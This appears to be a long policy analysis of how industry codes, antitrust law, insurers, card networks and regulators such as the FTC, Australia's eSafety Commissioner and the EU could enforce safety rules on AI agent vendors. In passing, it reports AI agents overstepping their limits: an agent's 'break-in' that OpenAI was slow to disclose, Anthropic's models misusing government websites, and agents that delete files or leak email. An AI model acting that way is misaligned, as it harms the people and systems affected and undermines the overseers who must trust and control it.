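*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compares four industry codes to study how the threat of expulsion affects who joins. The associations for chemical distributors and for forestry and paper companies were prepared to expel members. The chemical makers' association let members see who was behind on its code but had expelled nobody. The textile makers' association relied on peer pressure, and its code was optional even for members, only about a third of whom took part.

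The study found that heavily polluting firms were more likely to join when a code carried no real threat of expulsion. A credible threat seemed to prevent this. That fits the theory of adverse selection, because a careless firm has little to gain from a membership it will soon lose.

The comparison covers only four codes, and the industries differed in other ways. Chemical distributors, for example, had large customers who wanted proof of good practice, which could have discouraged careless firms from joining regardless of any penalties the association threatened. The result also concerns only who joins, not how members behave afterwards. A threat of expulsion could keep careless agent vendors out of an association without making them any more careful. Buyers would get a more reliable badge, but it would protect people from non-members' agents only if buyers used it to choose vendors.

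### What a sanction has to cost

Suppose a vendor would gain $4 million by releasing an untested agent, and the association has a 30 per cent chance of discovering this and punishing the vendor. Membership is worth $1 million to the vendor, which earns $60 million a year from customers who might insist on the association's certificate. These figures are invented.

| Sanction | Cost to the vendor | Expected cost at 30 per cent | Enough to deter? |
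|---|---|---|---|
| Modest fine | $500,000 | $150,000 | No |
| Expulsion from an association it does not need | $1 million | $300,000 | No |
| Three months without those customers | $15 million | $4.5 million | Just |
| A year without those customers | $60 million | $18 million | Easily |

A bigger fine would not help much, because the vendor would resign rather than pay more than $1 million. Even if the association caught and punished every breach, expulsion would cost the vendor only a quarter of what it had gained. Of the penalties considered here, only losing customers would cost the vendor more than it gained.

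A shorter ban can be a better deterrent than a longer one. A board might hesitate to impose a penalty that could ruin a member and lead to years of litigation. If this hesitation cut the chance of a year-long ban to one in twenty, the ban's expected cost would be $3 million, and the vendor would release the untested agent. A three-month suspension that the board was willing to use would deter the vendor better. The association could also end the suspension early once the agent passed its tests, which would give the vendor a reason to run them quickly.

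An association can cut a vendor off from customers only if other companies refuse to deal with that vendor, and competitors who organise such a refusal may break the law.

### Antitrust law and joint refusals to deal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that suffers from an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses.

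In the 1930s, members of the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, an association of dress designers and manufacturers, refused to supply shops that sold cheap copies of their designs. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings and fined members who broke its rules. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled this illegal, even if the copying harmed the designers. It objected that the Guild had become an "extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals. An association whose members jointly refused to deal with careless agent vendors would have a better motive but would look uncomfortably similar.

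In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against the exchange because it had not followed fair procedure. Harold Silver, a securities dealer, depended on private telephone lines to firms that belonged to the exchange. The exchange ordered its members to disconnect him without warning and refused to tell him why. The Court held that this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. The exchange's duty under federal law to police its members might have justified the order if it had given Silver an explanation and a chance to respond. A private association of agent vendors would be in a weaker position because no federal law gives it such a duty.

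The Court was more tolerant in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something shops needed to compete. An association can therefore expel a vendor fairly safely if the vendor hardly needs membership to compete. The legal risk rises when expulsion would keep the vendor from competing, which is also when the threat of expulsion is most likely to deter violations.

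Associations still have some room to discipline members. According to the FTC, antitrust enforcers became more receptive to self-regulation partly because they lacked the resources and expertise to manage every market in detail. An association would face less antitrust risk if it applied objective safety rules, gave the vendor notice and reasons, and let people who don't compete with the vendor hear its appeal. It could then publish the result and let each customer decide separately whether to keep buying. This is legally safer than telling members to stop dealing with the vendor, but it works only if customers care about the result.

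### The dispute over an exemption

AI companies' plans to cooperate on safety turned this into a political dispute in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. He asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption.

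On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. If courts accept that reasoning, companies will have a reason not to ask in public what the law allows.

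Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had already introduced a bill on the subject, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in the Senate on 23 July. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information or help each other with serious AI security risks, and when they agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks. Before any agreed delay, they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. Anyone relying on the exemption in court would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

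Senators at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the Schiff and Banks bill. One of these groups, Encode AI, argued that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had similarly warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter joint testing even when it was clearly beneficial. Lawfare considers an agreed pause in development the hardest case, because each company would stop work on its most profitable products only if its rivals did the same.

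Opponents of the exemption suspect the companies' motives. The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the exemption the companies wanted as broad, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

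Others think the companies already have enough freedom to cooperate on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented the views of a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding endangered the public.

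Many panel members did want government guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Lawfare also suggests guidance confirming that officials will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. An association could ask for a letter about its disciplinary rules before using them. The letter would not prevent a private lawsuit like the one the four consumers brought, so an exemption would protect companies better in that respect.

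The bill would probably do little to help an association punish a careless agent vendor. It covers serious risks such as theft by foreign adversaries, help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. It would not usually cover a payroll agent that paid the wrong people. The bill states that its protection for sharing information does not permit boycotts, but it contains no such statement about agreements to limit deployment. Companies might therefore argue that they could jointly refuse to supply a dangerous agent. They would first have to notify the Justice Department, and if they sold rival agents, they might struggle to prove that they had acted almost entirely for security reasons.

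### Card networks

The payment card industry separates writing the rules from punishing those who break them, which reduces the antitrust problem. In 2006 five card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, set up a council to maintain a common security standard for businesses that handle card details. Each network, rather than the council, enforces the standard through its contracts with the banks that process shops' card payments. A network can fine the bank, which usually passes the fine on to the shop. A shop that loses its bank may be unable to accept cards.

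In late 2006 Visa announced monthly fines of up to $25,000 for banks whose large merchants had not proved compliance, and rewards for banks whose merchants had. By Visa's count, the share of its largest American merchants that complied rose from about one in eight in 2006 to about three-quarters by the end of 2007. Other things, such as publicity about data thefts, may have contributed, but reports of such rapid change are rare among voluntary codes.

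The networks can also put a company out of business. In 2005 CardSystems Solutions, which processed payments for merchants, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems, exposing up to 40 million card accounts. Visa and American Express said they would stop letting it handle their cards, and another payments company bought it before the end of the year. The threat of losing access to the networks had led CardSystems to undergo a security assessment, which it passed the year before the breach, but the assessment had not ensured that its data were safe.

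The threat also did not keep companies compliant all year. Verizon, which sells these assessments, reported that about 55 per cent of the organisations it examined in 2016 met the whole standard at an interim check, but only about 28 per cent did in 2019. If annual audits allow such lapses in card security, they would probably allow more in AI agents, which change faster.

Card networks could apply the same method to agents that make payments. A network could refuse payments from an agent unless its vendor kept a record of the customer's approval, and it could check the vendor's log against its own transaction data. Mastercard's Agent Pay service, announced in 2025, already requires agents to register. But a network cannot see when an agent deletes files or leaks email, and it has little financial reason to prevent either.

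### Model suppliers, app stores and cloud hosts

A company that supplies a vendor's technology can cut the vendor off even faster. In January 2019 Apple discovered that Facebook had used a certificate meant for employees' apps to distribute a data-collecting app to the public. Apple revoked the certificate, and Facebook's internal iPhone apps stopped working until Apple restored it about a day later. OpenAI could similarly withdraw the models behind HubSpot's Breeze agents, and a cloud company could stop hosting a vendor's software.

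Companies that supply AI models often sell products that compete with their customers' products, so they may cut off a vendor for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2025 Anthropic abruptly cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. A vendor cut off for a supposed safety breach could reasonably wonder whether the supplier just wanted to take its customers. An association could help by having independent investigators examine the alleged breach and publish their findings before any supplier acted.

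If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed through SAFA to withdraw their models from a vendor, they could remove it from most of the market, since nearly all the agents in the 2025 index depended on those models. This would be an exceptionally strong private sanction, but it would also closely resemble the Fashion Originators' Guild's boycott. Each company could instead decide independently after reading the published findings, though a court might still infer a secret agreement if all three acted at once. The vendor might also escape the sanction by switching to an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw once the vendor has downloaded it.

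### Large buyers

Customers can often punish a supplier more easily than an association can punish its members, because the customers lose less by doing it. Nash calls this "lead industry regulation", in which large, well-known firms set rules for the companies that do business with them. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check their distributors' safety practices. Howard and colleagues studied 16 mid-sized chemical companies and found that all 16 had begun to demand more of their distributors, and a handful had dropped some that fell short. The same code had much less consistent effects on how the companies ran their own plants.

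The distributors' association toughened its code partly because of this pressure. Its members were tired of a different inspection from each manufacturer and wanted one audit that every manufacturer would accept. A group of 18 manufacturers then paid for an additional check on distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals. The ordinary audit might confirm that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading trucks, while the additional one examined how its workers unloaded them.

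The chemical makers faced similar demands from their own customers. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification to an international standard for environmental management. The chemical makers' association tried to persuade the car companies to accept Responsible Care instead, but Ford wanted an independent audit.

Nash hypothesized that codes might work best when large companies enforced them on their trading partners, and she called for studies of whether such enforcement improved environmental results. In Boudreau's later experiment in Bangladesh, pressure from clothing companies increased compliance among their suppliers, which supported part of her hypothesis.

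Banks, hospitals and government departments could write the association's code into their contracts with AI agent vendors. The contracts could let them withhold payment if the vendor failed an audit, and they could check permissions and logs themselves. Vendors that sell mainly to consumers or small businesses would feel less pressure, because no single customer matters much to them. Large buyers also have little reason to punish a vendor for harm to strangers.

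### A mutual insurer

Insurance could give vendors a financial stake in each other's conduct. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist propose a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders) for frontier AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that lawsuits are a poor substitute because courts are slow and ill-equipped, and most cases settle without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

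Suppose ten companies own such an insurer in equal shares, and it has to pay $200 million for an accident at one of them. Each company bears $20 million of the loss, so each has a reason to inspect the others beforehand. The insurer can raise a careless member's premium, refuse to cover a particular agent until it passes the insurer's tests, or cancel the policy. It can start with a small penalty and increase it, justifying each step by the claims it expects to pay. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer already uses safety grades this way.

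Competitors sometimes insure each other. Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) points out that many of the largest American law firms belong to mutual insurers, and argues that making AI companies share liability would encourage them to monitor one another. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar case for ordinary insurers. American car insurers fund an institute that rates car safety, and they want accurate ratings because they pay for the accidents.

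Dattani and his co-authors have a commercial interest here. He and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that certifies and insures agents, and Trout, who wrote *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), was a research fellow there. AIUC could gain if AI companies came to regard insurance as necessary, although a mutual might also compete with it for business. Their argument could still be right, but nobody has yet shown that insuring AI companies makes their products safer.

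One difficulty is that a company may find another insurer. In an earlier article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist praised the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752, for encouraging brick construction and fire prevention. About three decades later, the Contributionship stopped insuring houses with trees in front of them because it considered trees a fire hazard. Owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival mutual in 1784, which covered them for a higher premium. An AI company that lost its cover might likewise find an insurer with looser safety requirements and a higher premium.

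An insurer also has no reason to raise a vendor's premium for accidents that nobody traces to the vendor's agents. Because AI agents have a short claims history, insurers would at first set premiums largely by judgement. A large enough disaster could bankrupt the insurer.

Organising as an insurer would not remove the antitrust limit either. The McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. The mutual could refuse to insure a company because of the risk, but it could not safely organise its members to stop trading with that company. A vendor without insurance could stay in business unless its customers or the law required cover.

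## How much depends on the state standing behind the code?

Several of the strongest private enforcers, including INPO and FINRA, have had government backing. An economic model of self-regulation shows that such backing can matter a great deal even when officials rarely use it.

### Why an association enforces too little

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulator that wants its members to earn as much as possible and decides how often to investigate them for fraud. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) assigns numerical values to the model for a laboratory experiment.

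An adviser invests a client's money. One time in four the investment pays $200, and otherwise it pays $20. The client can't see the result, so an adviser who makes $200 can report $20 and keep the other $180. To prevent this, the client can promise a bonus, b, for reporting $200. The self-regulator investigates a report of $20 with probability p, and an adviser it catches lying loses everything. Advisers in the experiment's version dislike risk and value an amount of money by its square root, so honesty pays when

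√b ≥ (1 − p) × √180

If nobody investigates, the bonus has to be the full $180. A 32 per cent chance of investigation reduces the required bonus to $83, and a 67 per cent chance reduces it to about $20. More clients put their money elsewhere when the bonus is high.

| Chance of investigation | Bonus needed | Clients who invest | Advisers' payoff | Clients' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
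| 32% | $83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | $20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

Advisers' and clients' payoffs are in different units, so they can't be compared. A self-regulator that answers only to advisers chooses 32 per cent, although clients would be better off with 67. Even if advisers compete fiercely in every other way, jointly controlling enforcement lets them charge more, much as a monopoly would.

Now suppose a government can investigate too. Its investigations cost four times as much, clients pay for them, and it decides how many to make after seeing what the self-regulator does. If the self-regulator investigates 32 per cent of reports, the government investigates another 32 per cent, and the advisers' payoff falls from 17 to 10. If the self-regulator does nothing, the government investigates 67 per cent, and the advisers get 8. But if the self-regulator investigates 67 per cent, the government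 has no reason to add anything, and the advisers get 11, which is the best they can do. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that the self-regulator enforces "just enough to pre-empt any government enforcement".

The government in this example never investigates anyone, yet its presence nearly doubles the clients' payoff. A regulator that brings few cases may therefore be very effective or completely useless, and you can't tell which from the number of cases. The result also depends on the government being willing to act, because a self-regulator that expected it to do nothing would go back to 32 per cent.

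Van Koten and Ortmann tested the model on 168 people in Prague, who played the self-regulator or the government over ten rounds. By the last few rounds, 50 to 60 per cent of pairs were making the choices the theory predicts, compared with the 11 per cent expected by chance. The people playing the government nearly always responded sensibly. Those playing the self-regulator had more trouble, because they had to work out in advance how the government would react. Van Koten and Ortmann consider the predictions confirmed. That slightly overstates the result, since at least 40 per cent of pairs still made other choices. The players could also see all the payoffs, while a real association would have to guess them.

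The model leaves out two problems that matter for AI agents. It assumes that an investigation always uncovers the truth, and it counts only harm to customers, who can take their business elsewhere. A stranger whose website an agent damages has no such choice. A later paper, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), warns that a self-regulator's investigations can also displace the punishment a firm would otherwise face from losing customers' trust, which may leave customers worse off.

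### When factories kept their promises

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began offering lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Companies that used the policy were in effect promising to police themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to investigate the conditions under which that promise led to better compliance.

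Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely through inspections. But the EPA also sometimes wrote to companies in a particular industry, encouraging them to audit themselves and warning of closer scrutiny if they didn't. Facilities that committed under such a threat were less likely to follow through than those that committed without one. Facilities with poor compliance records, where the public most needed self-policing to work, were also less likely to follow through.

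A company that promises under threat may see the promise as the way to end the threat. But companies that volunteered may have cared more about compliance from the start. The EPA did not assign threats or inspections at random, so the study can't fully separate these explanations.

The model, in which a threat makes the self-regulator work harder, assumes a government that keeps watching and reacts to what the self-regulator does. Repeated inspections are closer to that than the EPA's letters, which asked for something a company could deliver once. This difference may explain why the finding about threats seems to contradict the model.

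American AI policy in the autumn of 2026 looked more like the letters. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people. The document raised the possibility of turning the promises into law, but it was not legally enforceable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*). The study of the EPA's programme gives little reason to expect much from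 promises made under this kind of pressure if nobody inspects the companies.

### Punishing broken promises as deception

A voluntary promise can still become legally enforceable. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company deceives its customers if it advertises a safeguard that it doesn't use. If an AI developer told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could bring a case, even though the developer didn't have to make any such promise.

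The FTC has used this power to enforce an industry code. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking cookies. One charge was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an association of online advertising companies. The FTC could demand a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. A first offence usually brings only an order, and breaking that order can bring a fine of more than $50,000 per violation.

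Certifiers can also be liable. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. The FTC found that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. An association that advertised annual audits of AI agent vendors and then neglected them would run the same risk, though a penalty of that size would do little to deter one funded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

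Sellers of AI have already faced such cases. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites the FTC's actions against DoNotPay and Air AI as evidence that existing consumer law covers new technology. DoNotPay paid $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

The FTC's biggest inquiry into AI safety became public the day after the White House accord. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called it the first major American regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI incidents. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it also involved the outside evaluator METR. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas requested documents on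 security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Investigators can use these to compare what a company told its customers with what it did. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. By late October the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives but had not announced charges against either company.

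Deception law covers any vendor that sells to the public, so HubSpot could not avoid it by staying out of an association. Subpoenas can also uncover skipped tests and deleted logs that outsiders would never see. But a vendor can protect itself by making only vague promises, such as "industry-leading safety", that are almost impossible to prove false. An association could reduce this problem by making every member publish specific commitments, such as "our agents ask before every payment over $100". A member that broke the code would then usually be breaking a public promise too.

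### Industry codes that a regulator registers

Australia lets industry associations write rules for online safety but decides whether they are good enough. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, can ask an industry to draft a code. If the draft provides adequate protection, the Commissioner registers it, and it applies to every company in that part of the industry, including those outside the associations. If the draft falls short, the Commissioner can write a binding standard. A company that ignores the rules risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

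The Commissioner has shown that this threat is real. In 2023 associations including the Digital Industry Group, which represents Google and Meta among others, submitted eight codes on material such as child sexual abuse. The Commissioner registered five and rejected two, for messaging services and for a broad group of websites and file storage services, because they didn't require companies to do enough to detect the worst material. The Commissioner held back the eighth, for search engines, because it didn't cover the generative AI that Google and Microsoft were adding to search. The associations revised it within months, and the Commissioner registered it that September. This is close to what DeMarzo and colleagues predict, since the associations accepted a stricter code when the alternative was a rule they wouldn't control.

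Replacing the two rejected codes took much longer. The Commissioner's own standards took effect in December 2024, about eighteen months after the rejection. An AI agent might go through dozens of versions in that time, so a regulator for agents would need at least a temporary standard ready.

A second group of codes covers children's access to pornography and material about self-harm. In 2025 the Commissioner asked the associations to strengthen their drafts, partly because of concern about AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. The Commissioner registered the resulting codes in September 2025, and they took effect in March 2026. They require age checks on chatbots that can produce such material. Under the earlier rules, the Commissioner also formally warned a British company whose services people had used to make fake nude images of Australian schoolchildren.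 The company withdrew from Australia two months later.

These cases show that a regulator can get an industry to adopt stricter rules and can drive out an offender. They don't show whether Australian children see less harmful material, because that would take measurements from before and after the codes. The law concerns harmful content, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that paid the wrong supplier. A legislature could extend a similar arrangement to permissions and approval steps. Australia's planned AI regulator would set its standards through legislation instead.

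### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI models shows what happens when a voluntary code is backed by a compulsory law. It isn't strictly an industry code, because independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, with comments from companies and others. The AI Act has placed duties on developers of these models since August 2025, and signing and following the code is a recognised way to show compliance. Companies that refuse to sign still have the same duties but must show compliance some other way.

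Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed the code. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. In an ordinary association, both companies would have escaped the rules they disliked, but European law still applied to them, so they gave up only a convenient way of complying. The Commission also warned that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information.

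The safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks before release, allow outside evaluation in many cases, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, while OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about its agent's break-in.

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone under these provisions, and it promised to work with signatories that had not yet put everything in place. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and withdraw a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum would be $600 million. After four months, it is too early to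 tell whether signatories behave better than Meta, or whether the Commission will use its heaviest sanctions on an American company. The code regulates models, so a vendor that only builds agents on someone else's model is mostly outside it.

### Horse racing

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA) has more direct power than the European code or the Australian associations. It is a private body with statutory enforcement powers, and courts have disagreed about those powers. Horse Racing Nation's *Racing-related fatality rate at HISA tracks hits historic low* lists veterinary checks before races, monitoring of track surfaces and uniform medication control among HISA's requirements. Tracks must also report deaths within 72 hours of a race, according to the Daily Racing Form.

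Horse deaths are easier to count than most harms from AI agents, and the Jockey Club, which keeps the sport's national database, has counted them since 2009. That year there were 2.00 deaths per 1,000 starts. In 2021, the last full year before HISA's safety rules took effect, the rate was 1.39. In 2025, the rate at HISA's tracks was 1.04. HISA (2026) describes this as a decline of nearly 50 per cent since 2009.

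Nearly two-thirds of that decline came before HISA started. The rate fell faster afterwards, by about 0.09 a year compared with 0.05 before. But California and other states had already begun tightening their rules after a series of deaths at the Santa Anita track in 2019, so some of the later improvement might have happened without HISA.

Tracks outside HISA's authority had 1.21 deaths per 1,000 starts in 2025, according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *2025 Equine Injury Metrics Show Lowest Rate of Fatal Injury Since 2009*. The gap was far wider in 2024, when those tracks had 1.76 and HISA's had 0.90 (HISA, 2025). The death rate therefore fell a lot in 2025 at tracks outside HISA's rules and rose slightly at HISA's tracks. The rules are unlikely to have caused either change. The outside group is small and includes tracks in Louisiana and West Virginia, where a court blocked the rules, and its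 tracks may differ from HISA's in money, veterinary care and the horses they attract.

Quarterly figures vary even more. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2025, the rate at HISA's tracks fell from 1.35 to 0.85, according to Horse Racing Nation's *HISA report shows little change in racing-related death rate*. But between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025, it rose from 0.76 to 1.24 (HISA, 2025), then fell to 1.01 a year later (HISA, 2026). Someone could therefore claim a 37 per cent improvement or a 63 per cent deterioration, depending on which quarters they compared.

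The rate also depends on the kind of racing. The breeding website TrueNicks published 2025 rates of 1.13 on dirt and 0.87 on turf, and of 1.44 for two-year-olds and 0.87 for three-year-olds. A track that ran more turf races would therefore look safer without enforcing anything. The Daily Racing Form noted that HISA's 2025 rate was not statistically different from the Jockey Club's overall rate, but this is a weak test because the overall rate includes HISA's own tracks.

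HISA probably deserves some credit, since its rules target known causes of injury and the decline sped up after they took effect. The figures don't show how much, and they can't separate the effect of the law behind HISA from the effect of a single set of national rules, because both started at the same time.

### How the four kinds of backing compare

| | What triggers government action | Who has to comply | Would it cover HubSpot's agents? |
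|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | A false or broken public claim | Any company that makes one | Yes, if HubSpot misled its customers |
| Australia's registered codes | An inadequate draft, or a company's breach | Every company in that part of the industry | Only for harmful content |
| The EU's code | A breach of the law beneath the code | Developers of general-purpose models | Mostly not |
| HISA | Mainly HISA's own rules and cases, under FTC oversight | Covered tracks and the people who race there | Only if Congress created a similar body for agents |

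Australia's system and HISA deal most directly with a firm that refuses to join. Deception law is the easiest to use now, since it needs no new statute, but it lets each vendor decide how much to promise. The EU's code has the largest penalties on paper and the shortest track record.

### When the government is distant or political

Opponents of government backing can argue that all this assumes a competent and impartial state. A distant agency may take years to notice a problem, after vendors have already replaced the product. A politicised one may punish companies for their opinions or favour those with political connections. In both cases, vendors pay for lawyers and paperwork but are no more afraid to break the code.

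The argument has real force, and the earlier condition for deterrence can be adapted to show why. What deters a vendor is how much a breach increases its chance of punishment:

G < (p₁ − p₀) × S

Here p₁ is the chance of punishment if the vendor breaks the rule, and p₀ is the chance if it complies. Suppose a vendor would gain $2 million by skipping its tests, and the government might impose a $20 million penalty. If the vendor has a 30 per cent chance of punishment when it skips the tests and none when it runs them, skipping them adds $6 million to its expected penalty, so it runs them. But if the vendor is out of political favour and has a 25 per cent chance of punishment even when it complies, skipping the tests adds only $1 million, so it skips them.

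The DeMarzo model leads to an even worse result. Suppose the government investigates 32 per cent of advisers' reports whatever the self-regulator does. The advisers then do best if their self-regulator investigates nobody. Their payoff is 14, against 10 if it investigates 32 per cent and 0 if it investigates 67 per cent. The clients get 4, less than the 7 they would have with no government. They have the same protection as before but pay four times as much for it. A government that ignores how well an association enforces its code gives the association no reason to enforce it.

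Some events in 2026 support this concern. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also co-chaired Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", which responded to Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by requiring the whole industry to report incidents immediately. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. But the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and demanded testimony from people at other companies, and Anthropic's models had in fact misused government websites. Outsiders, including other vendors, can't easily tell whether the agency was acting on evidence or a grudge, and that uncertainty weakens the deterrent.

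Even so, the facilities in Short and Toffel's study kept their promises more often when regulators watched them closely. Those regulators apparently strengthened self-policing by doing ordinary inspections and enforcing known rules. This is some evidence against public enforcement generally driving out private enforcement, though the study covers individual companies, not an association.

Legislators can also leave officials less room for favouritism. Australia's law sets out when the Commissioner may reject a code and what follows, whereas the White House accord leaves nearly everything to the president. Having several enforcers helps too. A vendor on good terms with the federal government still has to worry about state attorneys general, the European Commission and, before long, an Australian regulator. Gavoor suggests that Congress could later write the industry's standards into federal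 law to override state rules that conflict or go too far. That would make compliance simpler for vendors, but it could leave no other American authority able to enforce a code when the federal government lost interest in it.

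## Are AI agent vendors like the industries where codes worked?

A code that worked for nuclear plants or video game shops may not work for AI agents, even if a government backs it. Those industries had features that vendors can't create by writing better rules, such as publicly visible violations or a small number of firms. The few companies that develop the most capable models share some of these features, more than the many companies that sell agents do.

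| | Nuclear plants | Video game shops | Frontier model developers | Agent vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many firms, and how alike? | Dozens, very alike | A few big chains and many small shops, very alike | About a dozen, fairly alike | Hundreds, very different |
| Does one firm's failure hurt the rest? | Yes, badly | Somewhat, through the threat of a law | Somewhat | Probably not much |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Rarely | Easily | Rarely | Sometimes, in consumer products |
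| How fast does the product change? | Over years | The rule stayed the same for years | Over months | Over weeks |
| Can a firm stay outside? | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes, easily |

INPO's visiting inspectors could judge another utility's plant because it was much like their own. AI agents have less in common than nuclear plants do. Staufer and colleagues sorted the thirty products they studied into twelve chat assistants, five browser agents and thirteen platforms for automating business tasks. They left out specialised products, such as agents for legal work, and they mention a public directory of more than 600 agents. Someone who tests browser agents might be a poor judge of how much access a hospital's scheduling agent needs. A large association could set up a section for each kind of agent, but each section would need its own rules and inspectors.

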